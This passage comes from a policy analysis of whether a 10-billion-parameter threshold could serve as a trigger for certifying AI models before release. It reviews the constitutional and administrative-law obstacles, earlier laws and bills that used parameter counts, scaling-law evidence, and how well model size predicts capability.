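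Certification would have trouble meeting two of these safeguards. Clear standards need pass marks, which testers do not yet have. The fourth safeguard puts the burden of proof on the government, but certification normally puts it on the developer. A law could require the developer to take part in tests but make the agency prove in court that the model is dangerous. That would be easier to defend, but closer to the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act than to the approval system in the Sanders-Casar bill.

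The safeguards are unnecessary if a court considers the law content-neutral, meaning that it does not single out particular ideas or subjects. The court would then ask only whether the law is substantially related to an important government interest. The trigger looks neutral because a parameter count has nothing to do with subject matter, but the certification standard may not be, since a test for instructions on making biological weapons examines the content of a model's answers. If a court called the law content-based, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A developer could then challenge the law as over-inclusive, because it covers harmless models above 10 billion parameters, and under-inclusive, because it misses dangerous ones below that threshold.

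The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring evidence of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think judges would treat help with biological weapons similarly but might find the risk of losing control of an AI too speculative. Lower courts have also upheld limits on software, including files for 3D-printed guns, because of what it does.

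In March 2026 a federal judge found that a California law requiring summaries of training data probably does not violate the First Amendment, according to Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which courts protect less than other speech. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed. A broad ruling in its favour could threaten the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Certification would also require developers to disclose information, though mostly to the certifier rather than the public.

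In August 2026 another federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic by trying to ban the company's products across federal agencies. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. An agency that can refuse certificates would have similar opportunities to punish critics, although the case was not about approval before release.

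A lawsuit by Legion, a company that makes software for lawyers, is a more direct test. Legion sued over the June order after losing access to Fable 5. The Commerce Secretary had told Anthropic that it needed permission before exporting the two models or giving foreign nationals access to them, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The government has since lifted the restrictions, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In late October, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still described it as unclear whether weights are speech, and recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing law. A secret standard would not provide those protections, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect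 Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models.

### What an agency may do without Congress

According to Mark and Scher, no existing federal agency could set up general certification by itself. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president secure supplies for national defence, to require reports from AI developers in 2023. Mark and Scher doubt that the Act would support a ban on publishing weights, because software, which anyone can copy, is not a scarce material.

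Even with a new law, the agency would be slow to issue rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Those steps could take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. A separate law on government paperwork could add months whenever the agency wanted to ask developers new questions. Agencies can skip public comment in an emergency, but judges interpret that exception narrowly. During the pandemic, one judge blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because it had been issued without public comment. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI certification from many of these procedures.

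An agency must also give evidence for its choices, or a court can strike them down as "arbitrary and capricious". If the agency chose 10 billion parameters as the trigger, it would have to explain why a model with 9 billion didn't need certification. Congress could avoid that requirement by writing the number into the law, but then only Congress could change it.

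## Where have laws and bills used parameter counts?

Legislators have mostly used parameter counts to help define a type of AI model, and have used other tests to determine who has which obligations. Their definitions use figures of one billion and "tens of billions". In 2023, an advocacy group came closer to a 10-billion-parameter rule by proposing that a high parameter count could be enough to require a licence. Its next draft used training compute instead.

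### "Tens of billions" in Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by parameter count. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a law article, such a model must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It must also be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from answers found in the data itself, such as the next word of a text), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health.

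A model had to meet all of these conditions, so the parameter threshold could only narrow the category. The order's first example of a serious risk was making it much easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction. A model with 8 billion parameters that could do this would have fallen outside the definition. The threshold was also vague, since a lawyer could argue that "tens of billions" starts at 10 billion or at 20 billion.

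The answer made little difference to developers. The order required companies to report to the government on their dual-use models, but it told the Commerce Department to define which models this covered. Until the department did so, the order used only training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A model with 20 billion parameters would have needed about 830 trillion training tokens to reach the general threshold, so developers of models that size had nothing to report. But a biological model with 5 billion parameters would have reached the lower threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

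The parameter count did affect a government study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the study and adopted the order's definition, which required "tens of billions" of parameters. NTIA acknowledges in its *Glossary* that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" more broadly, without that requirement. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters was therefore not a foundation model in the study's terms, although far more people could run it on their own computers than could run one ten times the size.

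### One billion in American bills

Massachusetts bill S.31, which State Senator Barry Finegold introduced in 2023, relied much more heavily on parameter count. It would have required companies operating generative AI models with at least one billion parameters to register with the state's attorney general, assess risks regularly and watermark the text their models produced. The bill had no separate test of danger, compute or number of users, so a company running GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The bill would not have required certification, and it did not pass.

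In Congress, Representative Don Beyer proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in 2023 and again in 2026, both times with a figure of one billion parameters. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require developers to publish information about their models' training data, limitations and test results. Its definition of a foundation model resembles the one in Biden's order, but it covers a model that "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters" rather than one that "contains" tens of billions. The word "generally" makes the size requirement looser, so the FTC could argue that a model with 900 million parameters qualifies if it has the other features.

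Even a model well above one billion would not necessarily bring any duties. A company is covered only if its foundation model also meets one of four further tests:

- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumers, civil rights or public health;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
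- it took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The bill would let the FTC update the figures for users, downloads and compute as technology changes, but only Congress could change the one-billion-parameter figure. This matters less than it would for a certification trigger, because nearly any model with 10 million users would probably have more than one billion parameters anyway. Fully open-source models would be exempt whatever their size.

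### One billion in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act mentions parameters in two places, for different purposes. Recital 98, which concerns whether a model is general-purpose, says that models "with at least a billion of parameters" trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision "should be considered to display significant generality". Recitals explain a European law's aims and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties by themselves. The Act's binding definition of a general-purpose model contains no number.

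The recital treats size as a sign that a model can do many different tasks, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model is dangerous. A model with 2 billion parameters might answer questions on hundreds of subjects but give little help with any attack.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for the European Commission to consider when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, which brings the Act's heaviest duties. The number of parameters is one criterion. Others include the size or quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. The annex gives no parameter threshold and no formula for weighing the criteria, so the Commission could designate a small model with worrying test results or decide not to designate a huge but weak one.

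### How the Commission turned parameters into compute

Recital 98 paired the one-billion figure with "a large amount of data" but didn't say how much, so developers could not tell from size alone whether a model was general-purpose. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission replaced both conditions with a single threshold for training compute. It now presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt.

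The Commission wanted a test that many developers could apply easily, and considered it impossible to list every ability that makes a model general. It chose compute because it reflects both parameters and training data, so a single threshold could cover both. It called compute an imperfect proxy and said it would keep looking for alternatives that smaller companies could use, possibly including benchmarks.

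To find the number, the Commission took eight widely used models with very roughly one billion parameters and estimated the compute for each. It did not name them. In order of size, they were:

| Parameters | Training data or chip time | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 1 billion (image model) | 200,000 chip-hours | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |
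| 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 0.75 × 10^23 |

The largest model is the only one clearly below the threshold, and the smallest is above it. Their compute differs by a factor of nearly nine and does not rise with size. One reason is that some developers train on the same data repeatedly. The model with 2.6 billion parameters had only 61 billion distinct tokens, but its developer trained it on them 164 times.

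The choice of models also affected the result. An earlier draft of the guidelines had a different threshold and included several models below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later removed these models because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, and it did not consider them typical of the models the Act should cover. The threshold therefore reflects a decision about whom to regulate as well as a measurement of how much compute one billion parameters need. Even without those models, 10^23 is towards the bottom of the sample, whose median is about 1.6 × 10^23.

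The conversion also depends on when the Commission made it. A dense model with one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, a lot of text even by recent standards. The Commission said only that this much compute was typical for a model of that size at the time of writing. If developers start training on more data, models with a few hundred million parameters will routinely pass the threshold, though the figure in Recital 98 will still be one billion.

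A model with 10 billion parameters reaches the same threshold at about 1.7 trillion training tokens. The imaginary university model, with 12 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, would use 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP and be presumed general-purpose. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would not be, although it has ten times the number of parameters in the recital.

The European Commission's guidelines allow exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text and used ten times the threshold. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose either. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation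 of the Act.

### The Center for AI Policy's licensing proposal

The Center for AI Policy announced itself in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. It wanted Congress to create a federal authority to license the development of frontier AI. Under its proposal, a model would have counted as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria: its parameter count, more than 1 trillion training tokens, its training cost, or a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

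The parameter threshold was either 70 or 80 billion. One critic in the discussion complained about academic models with more than 80 billion parameters, while Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director, referred to "the 70B threshold" in a reply. The difference would have mattered because the largest Llama 2 model, then the leading open-weight model, has 70 billion parameters.

A model had to meet only one of the Center's criteria, so each added criterion widened the category. A poor criterion could therefore catch harmless models even if the others were well chosen. In Biden's order, each added condition narrowed the category instead.

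Several commenters objected that this was happening. The token criterion covered nearly every recent language model, including the version of Llama 2 with only 7 billion parameters. One commenter searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, found 3,276 models, most of them presumably modified versions, and argued that each would need government review. Others pointed out that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 70 per cent on MMLU, and nobody in the discussion claimed that it could cause a catastrophe.

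A commenter called 1a3orn predicted that an agency receiving thousands of such applications might examine each one carefully and become so unpopular that politicians would abolish it, or it might approve nearly all of them without much thought. It might also do both, as the commenter accused the FDA of doing by approving useless products and blocking useful ones.

The parameter criterion drew a more technical complaint. It did not distinguish dense models from sparse ones, such as mixture-of-experts models. Suppose a laboratory trains a sparse model with 100 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, on 300 billion tokens. That takes

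6 × (5 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) = 9 × 10^21 FLOP.

A dense model with 60 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens, takes

6 × (6 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^11) = 3.24 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 36 times as much. Yet the first model would need a licence because of its parameter count, while the second would stay below both the parameter and token limits.

Larsen answered that the law needed a concrete definition, wide enough to give the authority power over any model that might be catastrophically dangerous. The law would not automatically ban the models it covered. He had set the MMLU threshold just above Llama 2's 68.9 per cent because people could already use Llama 2, so restricting weaker models would achieve little.

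The Center for AI Policy dropped the token criterion from its proposal, promised to exempt existing open-weight models, and planned lower tiers in which developers would only have to report. Models that met the definition but were clearly harmless would get a fast-track exemption. The center also withdrew a claim that the proposal would affect only a few companies, and said it would also affect people who build on those companies' models. Larsen said only that he would consider exempting sparse models. He worried that an exemption would complicate the law and create loopholes, and he knew of only about 40 models above the parameter threshold.

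Judging by that figure, the parameter criterion alone would probably not have overwhelmed the regulator. Most of the applications would have come from the token criterion and from modified copies of covered models. A parameter threshold could still produce too many applications if it were low enough to cover models that many people fine-tune.

Some commenters thought the Center should have admitted that its rules would become broad. One argued that if algorithms become twice as efficient each year, in ten years developers could achieve with 10^24 FLOP what would now take about 10^27. A regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold to stop dangerous models, and the rules would soon affect most people working on generative AI. Critics who wanted a narrower rule suggested using training cost alone, or comparing each model with the best current ones.

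In April 2024 the Center published a full model bill, which *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* goes through section by section. The boundary between the bill's two lowest tiers was initially 10^24 FLOP. Developers would face no restrictions below that threshold. Above it, they would have to register their training plans, test their models every month, and stop training and notify the government if a model scored 80 per cent on any of certain benchmarks. The higher tiers were based on dangerous or near-frontier capabilities, and models in them would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the parameters and deployment. A fast-track form of less than two pages would cover specialised systems such as fraud detectors.

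The new boundary was close to the old one for the largest Llama 2 model, which had caused most of the argument. Training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the new boundary of 10^24. The difference was large for later models. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* explains that Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would need registration and basic testing under the bill but not a full licence application, which was required only from 10^26. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, more than five times the 2023 threshold on either account.

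The Center for AI Policy changed its main trigger again in 2025. Its Responsible AI Act would exempt any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. In about two years, the group, which strongly favoured licensing, had moved from a trigger based on parameters to one based on operations, and then to one based on spending.

### Where 10 billion fits

Three American states and the EU have laws on the most capable general-purpose models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The numerical thresholds in these laws use compute or revenue rather than parameter count. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by revenue and spending, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes parameter count as being as easy to measure and verify as compute, but notes that compute usually tracks a model's performance more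 closely and is harder to manipulate. It still considers parameter count useful as a backup.

None of the laws, orders and bills described here uses the figure of 10 billion parameters, so it is best treated as a test case. It is ten times the one billion used in the American and European definitions, and it is at or just below the start of "tens of billions", depending on how one reads that phrase.

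The earlier texts offer little support for using parameter count as a certification trigger. The one-billion threshold was meant to separate general-purpose models from narrow ones, so it does not indicate where danger begins. "Tens of billions" appeared in a definition of dangerous models, but only together with a separate test of what the model could do. Under a 10-billion certification rule, the number alone would decide whether a developer had to stop and wait for approval. Wrongly including a harmless model would also have worse consequences for its developer. If the Commission wrongly presumes that such a model is general-purpose, the developer has to write documentation or argue for an exception, whereas a certification law could bar the developer from releasing it until a certifier has finished its work.

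## How well does parameter count predict what a model can do?

If a developer trains two models on the same data by the same method, the one with more parameters will usually be more capable. Parameter count is a much poorer guide when the models come from different developers or different years. For example, a 2026 model with 9 billion parameters scores higher on a test of graduate-level science than o1, one of the best models of 2024.

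### The case for size

Researchers use loss to measure how well a language model predicts text. The loss is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.00, or about 13.5 per cent, for the correct token.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

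loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She ordered a", the next word could be "coffee" or "taxi". A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, since a small model can't represent every pattern in the text. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

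If the data stay the same, only the middle term changes, and it shrinks as N grows. With 1 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.22 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 2.03 for 10 billion and 1.94 for 100 billion. A larger model therefore does better, but the second tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss less than half as much as the first.

The formula also implies that a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. They trained it on four times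 as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' main conclusions hold under different ways of counting parameters.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 200 billion tokens, but developers now commonly use trillions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for much longer is cheaper to run.

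### GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B

Two models that are now of mainly historical interest show how little the parameter count can reveal by itself. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and had 0.3 trillion training tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and had about 15 trillion training tokens. GPT-3 is about 22 times as large, but Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much compute to train. With the published constants, the predicted losses are:

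GPT-3: 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

Llama 3 8B: 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084 = 1.95

GPT-3's size reduces its performance very little, but its small amount of training text reduces it a lot. The reverse is true of Llama 3 8B, which performs slightly better overall despite being smaller.

That ranking depends on the constants, which turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team had rounded the constants too much, and its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is:

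loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This gives 2.01 for GPT-3 and 2.02 for Llama 3 8B, which reverses the order, but the difference is too small to rank the models. With either set of constants, the predicted losses are nearly equal despite the 22-fold difference in size, once the amount of text is taken into account.

Both predictions also extrapolate well beyond the original experiments. The largest model in those experiments had just over 16 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of Llama 3 8B's total. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the original formula's predictions get worse as researchers extrapolate to more compute.

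The two models' measured losses can't be compared directly, because OpenAI and Meta used different text and divided it into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to guess. The formula avoids this problem by assuming that both models learned from the same kind of data as Chinchilla, so it leaves out any improvement in data between 2020 and 2024.

GPT-3 scores 43.9 per cent on the MMLU test, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and Meta reported 66.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Some of the gap may come from test questions leaking into Llama 3's training data, because MMLU appeared after GPT-3 but years before Llama 3. Still, a regulator who judged the two by size would have expected GPT-3, the larger model, to score higher.

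### How quickly the required size has fallen

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how many parameters a given level of ability requires and how that number changes over time. They trained a series of small reference models to find how loss on test answers falls with model size and training data, then used larger open models to find how test scores rise as that loss falls. From these two relationships, they could estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match any given score.

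Sun Maosong's team defines a model's "effective size" as the size of a reference model that would perform equally well, and divides it by the actual size to get the model's "capability density". If a model with 4 billion parameters matches a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. The team calculated the density of 29 open models using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study, covering February 2023 to April 2025, put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

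At that rate, the parameter count needed for a given score falls tenfold in just under a year. An ability that first appeared in a model with 100 billion parameters would be available in a model below a 10-billion threshold about 12 months later.

That estimated rate is probably too fast for abilities in general. The trend follows only the best model at each date, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the tests and reference models. Developers may also have tuned their models to these well-known tests. Some of the researchers work at ModelBest, which helps develop small models, so they have an interest in the result.

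Density also rises when developers train models for longer, because the study assumes that every reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens. With the corrected loss formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is equivalent to one with about 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be nearly 3 without any improvement in method.

Epoch AI found, in data up to August 2025, that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about a year when people compared the models' answers without knowing which was which. Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular tests. Most of the models had more than 10 billion parameters,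 since the card can hold up to about 40 billion in compressed form. Laptops show a similar trend. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the top score among models that a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 points on a general index of ability in two years.

The table compares models under 10 billion parameters with leading models from the same period. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, each with four answer choices, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The scores come from Epoch's data, except those for Qwen3.5-9B, which come from Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed the model.

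| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 version | Undisclosed (Epoch lists 1.8 trillion) | 31% | Not listed |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 18% | 25% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Undisclosed | 47% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 30% | 41% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Undisclosed | 75% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
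| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 9 billion | 81.7% | 82.5% |

The small models went from worse than guessing on GPQA Diamond to above 80 per cent, while their size hardly changed. Qwen3.5-9B scores far above the best models of 2023 and early 2024 on this test, and above o1. VentureBeat points out that Qwen3.5-9B slightly outscores OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

A good score on these tests does not make Qwen3.5-9B as capable as o1 in every respect. Both tests have been public for years, and companies' own figures tend to be slightly higher than those of outside testers. Small models also still score poorly on harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, late in 2026, two good open models with around 30 billion parameters got only 7 and 15 per cent on HLE-Diamond, a set of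 very difficult academic questions.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, beat its 397-billion-parameter predecessor on nearly every coding test in the company's own comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 59.3 and the older model scored 52.5 (The Decoder, *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*). The older model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, so the new model has far fewer parameters in total but uses more of them for each token.

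### Why small models have improved

More training text explains part of the improvement, and better text explains some of the rest. Developers filter out repetitive or badly written pages, add more mathematics and code, and have other models write clear explanations and exercises. Microsoft designed Phi-4 largely around such synthetic text. In Epoch's data, Phi-4 has about 15 billion parameters and scores 57.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while Mistral Small 2, released three months earlier with 22 billion, scores 38 per cent. The two models differ in other ways, so better training text may not account for the whole gap.

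The effect of what happens after pre-training is easier to isolate, because several groups have started from the same model. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, with about 33 billion parameters, in September 2024. Within six months, other versions had much higher GPQA Diamond scores in Epoch's data:

| Version | Further training | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | Alibaba's standard training to follow instructions | 47% |
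| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | Distillation from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model | 62% |
| s1-32B | Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems, with reasoning written by a Google model | 59.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning by Alibaba | 59% |

All four rows have the same parameter count. For s1-32B, university researchers raised the score by more than 12 percentage points with only 1,000 examples.

Distillation can do this because the larger model's answers include its reasoning, which the smaller model learns to imitate. But Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and otherwise compressed models usually had a lower capability density than the originals, meaning they had lost more ability than their smaller size alone would explain.

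In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a program rewards it for correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company Sina combined reinforcement learning with other training to make VibeThinker-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, the model comes close to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. To rule out leaked answers, Sina also tested VibeThinker-3B on programming contests held after its training ended, and it solved 123 of 128 problems on the first attempt.

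Using more computation to answer a question also raises a model's scores. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers, and can check its work or try a different method. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a dense model with 9 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens does roughly as much arithmetic as one with 180 billion that writes 5,000. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, every model with an adjustable level of reasoning scored higher at higher settings. VibeThinker-3B's score on the olympiad problems rose from 76.4 to 80.6 when Sina used more computation to produce its answers.

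Reasoning models combine these last two methods, and their arrival in September 2024 coincided with faster progress. The top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

### What size still predicts

Parameter count remains a good predictor of how many obscure facts a model can recall. The model has to store each of these facts separately, because a fact such as the year a particular bridge was built helps with only one question, whereas a general method of solving equations works for millions of problems. Laboratory studies suggest that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter, so ten billion parameters could hold at most 2.5 to 5 gigabytes.

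Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models up to 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 open models, parameter count, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted knowledge better than the active count. However, Li removed any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which would tend to strengthen the link with size. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and other researchers may not find such a close fit.

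VibeThinker-3B does well in mathematics and programming but, as Li's argument would predict, falls far behind larger models on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. A small model might therefore be less useful for dangerous tasks that depend on rare facts. But its user could connect it to a search engine or give it the relevant documents, so its size would limit what it remembers more than what it can help with.

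The relationship with size is looser on broader tests. Researchers often express it as a correlation, where 1 means scores rise perfectly in line with size and 0 means there is no such pattern. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the ranking of 103 models by total parameters and their ranking on the paper's own measure of ability. *JFinBench* reports 0.82, but for only nine models. Size accounts for about two-thirds (0.82 squared) of the variation in those nine models' scores.

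Other studies find a weaker relationship between parameter count and performance. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, found a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models, using estimated sizes for the closed ones. It found no statistically significant relationship among the 14 models with published sizes, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one.

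These figures mostly come from samples that include both very small and very large models. A legal threshold has to separate models of similar size, which is much harder. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 models could tell that a person who had not seen an object being moved would look for it in the wrong place. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. On that trend, a model with 11 billion parameters would score only 0.7 points higher than one with 9 billion. The best of the 41 models had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest.

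Differences between models of similar size can be far greater than that. In *Information Capacity* (2025), three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 57.0 and 61.6 on a programming test, while Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 25.7. Larger models generally did better in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, but two models with about 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scored 0.815 and 0.336. On GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus scored higher than Qwen3 14B, at 68.9 per cent to 60 per cent.

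Two models of similar size can have the same overall score and still differ in an ability that matters to a certifier. Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B each score 20 on the general index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, a skill also important in hacking, Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 30 per cent and Qwen3.8 27B scores 6 per cent. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scores 6 on the general index. A Chinese model with half as many parameters scores 11, according to Artificial Analysis's *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026).

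Parameter count best predicts capability among models that one developer made at about the same time, because their data and methods are similar. In Qwen's figures, Qwen3.5-9B beats Qwen3.5-4B by 2 to 6 points on all five knowledge and science tests in the comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beats gpt-oss-20b on the same five tests by 3 to 9 points. One exception, in Epoch's data, is Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which scores one point higher than Hunyuan 7B on GPQA Diamond but lower on MMLU-Pro.

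A certifier could use this pattern to decide which model to test first. If the largest model in a family can't do something dangerous, the smaller models probably can't either, provided the developer trained them the same way. The certifier could not draw the same conclusion about another company's small model, or about next year's version from the same company.

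## Which models would a 10-billion-parameter line catch, and which would it miss?

We can judge a trigger by its false alarms and its misses. Nobody has a definitive list of dangerous models to check it against, so the verdicts in the table are rough. They assume that a developer wants to release each model today, and that a certifier should examine a model if its general abilities are close to the current best or if it has a specialised ability that could help cause a catastrophe.

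| Model | Released | Parameters | What it can do | 10-billion rule | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Undisclosed, almost certainly far above 10 billion | Hacking ability that OpenAI rates "Critical" | Caught | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion active) | General tasks, but behind today's best open models | Caught | Debatable |
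| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | Writes text in 46 languages, weakly by today's standards | Caught | No |
| NLLB-200 | 2022 | 54.5 billion | Only translates | Caught | No |
| Evo 2 40B | February 2025 | 40 billion | Analyses and writes DNA sequences | Caught | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 20.9 billion (3.6 billion active) | About as good as o3-mini, an early 2025 reasoning model | Depends on the count | Debatable |
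| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | About 9 billion | 81.7% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test | Missed | Debatable |
| Evo 2 7B | February 2025 | 7 billion | Same tasks as Evo 2 40B, less accurately | Missed | No |
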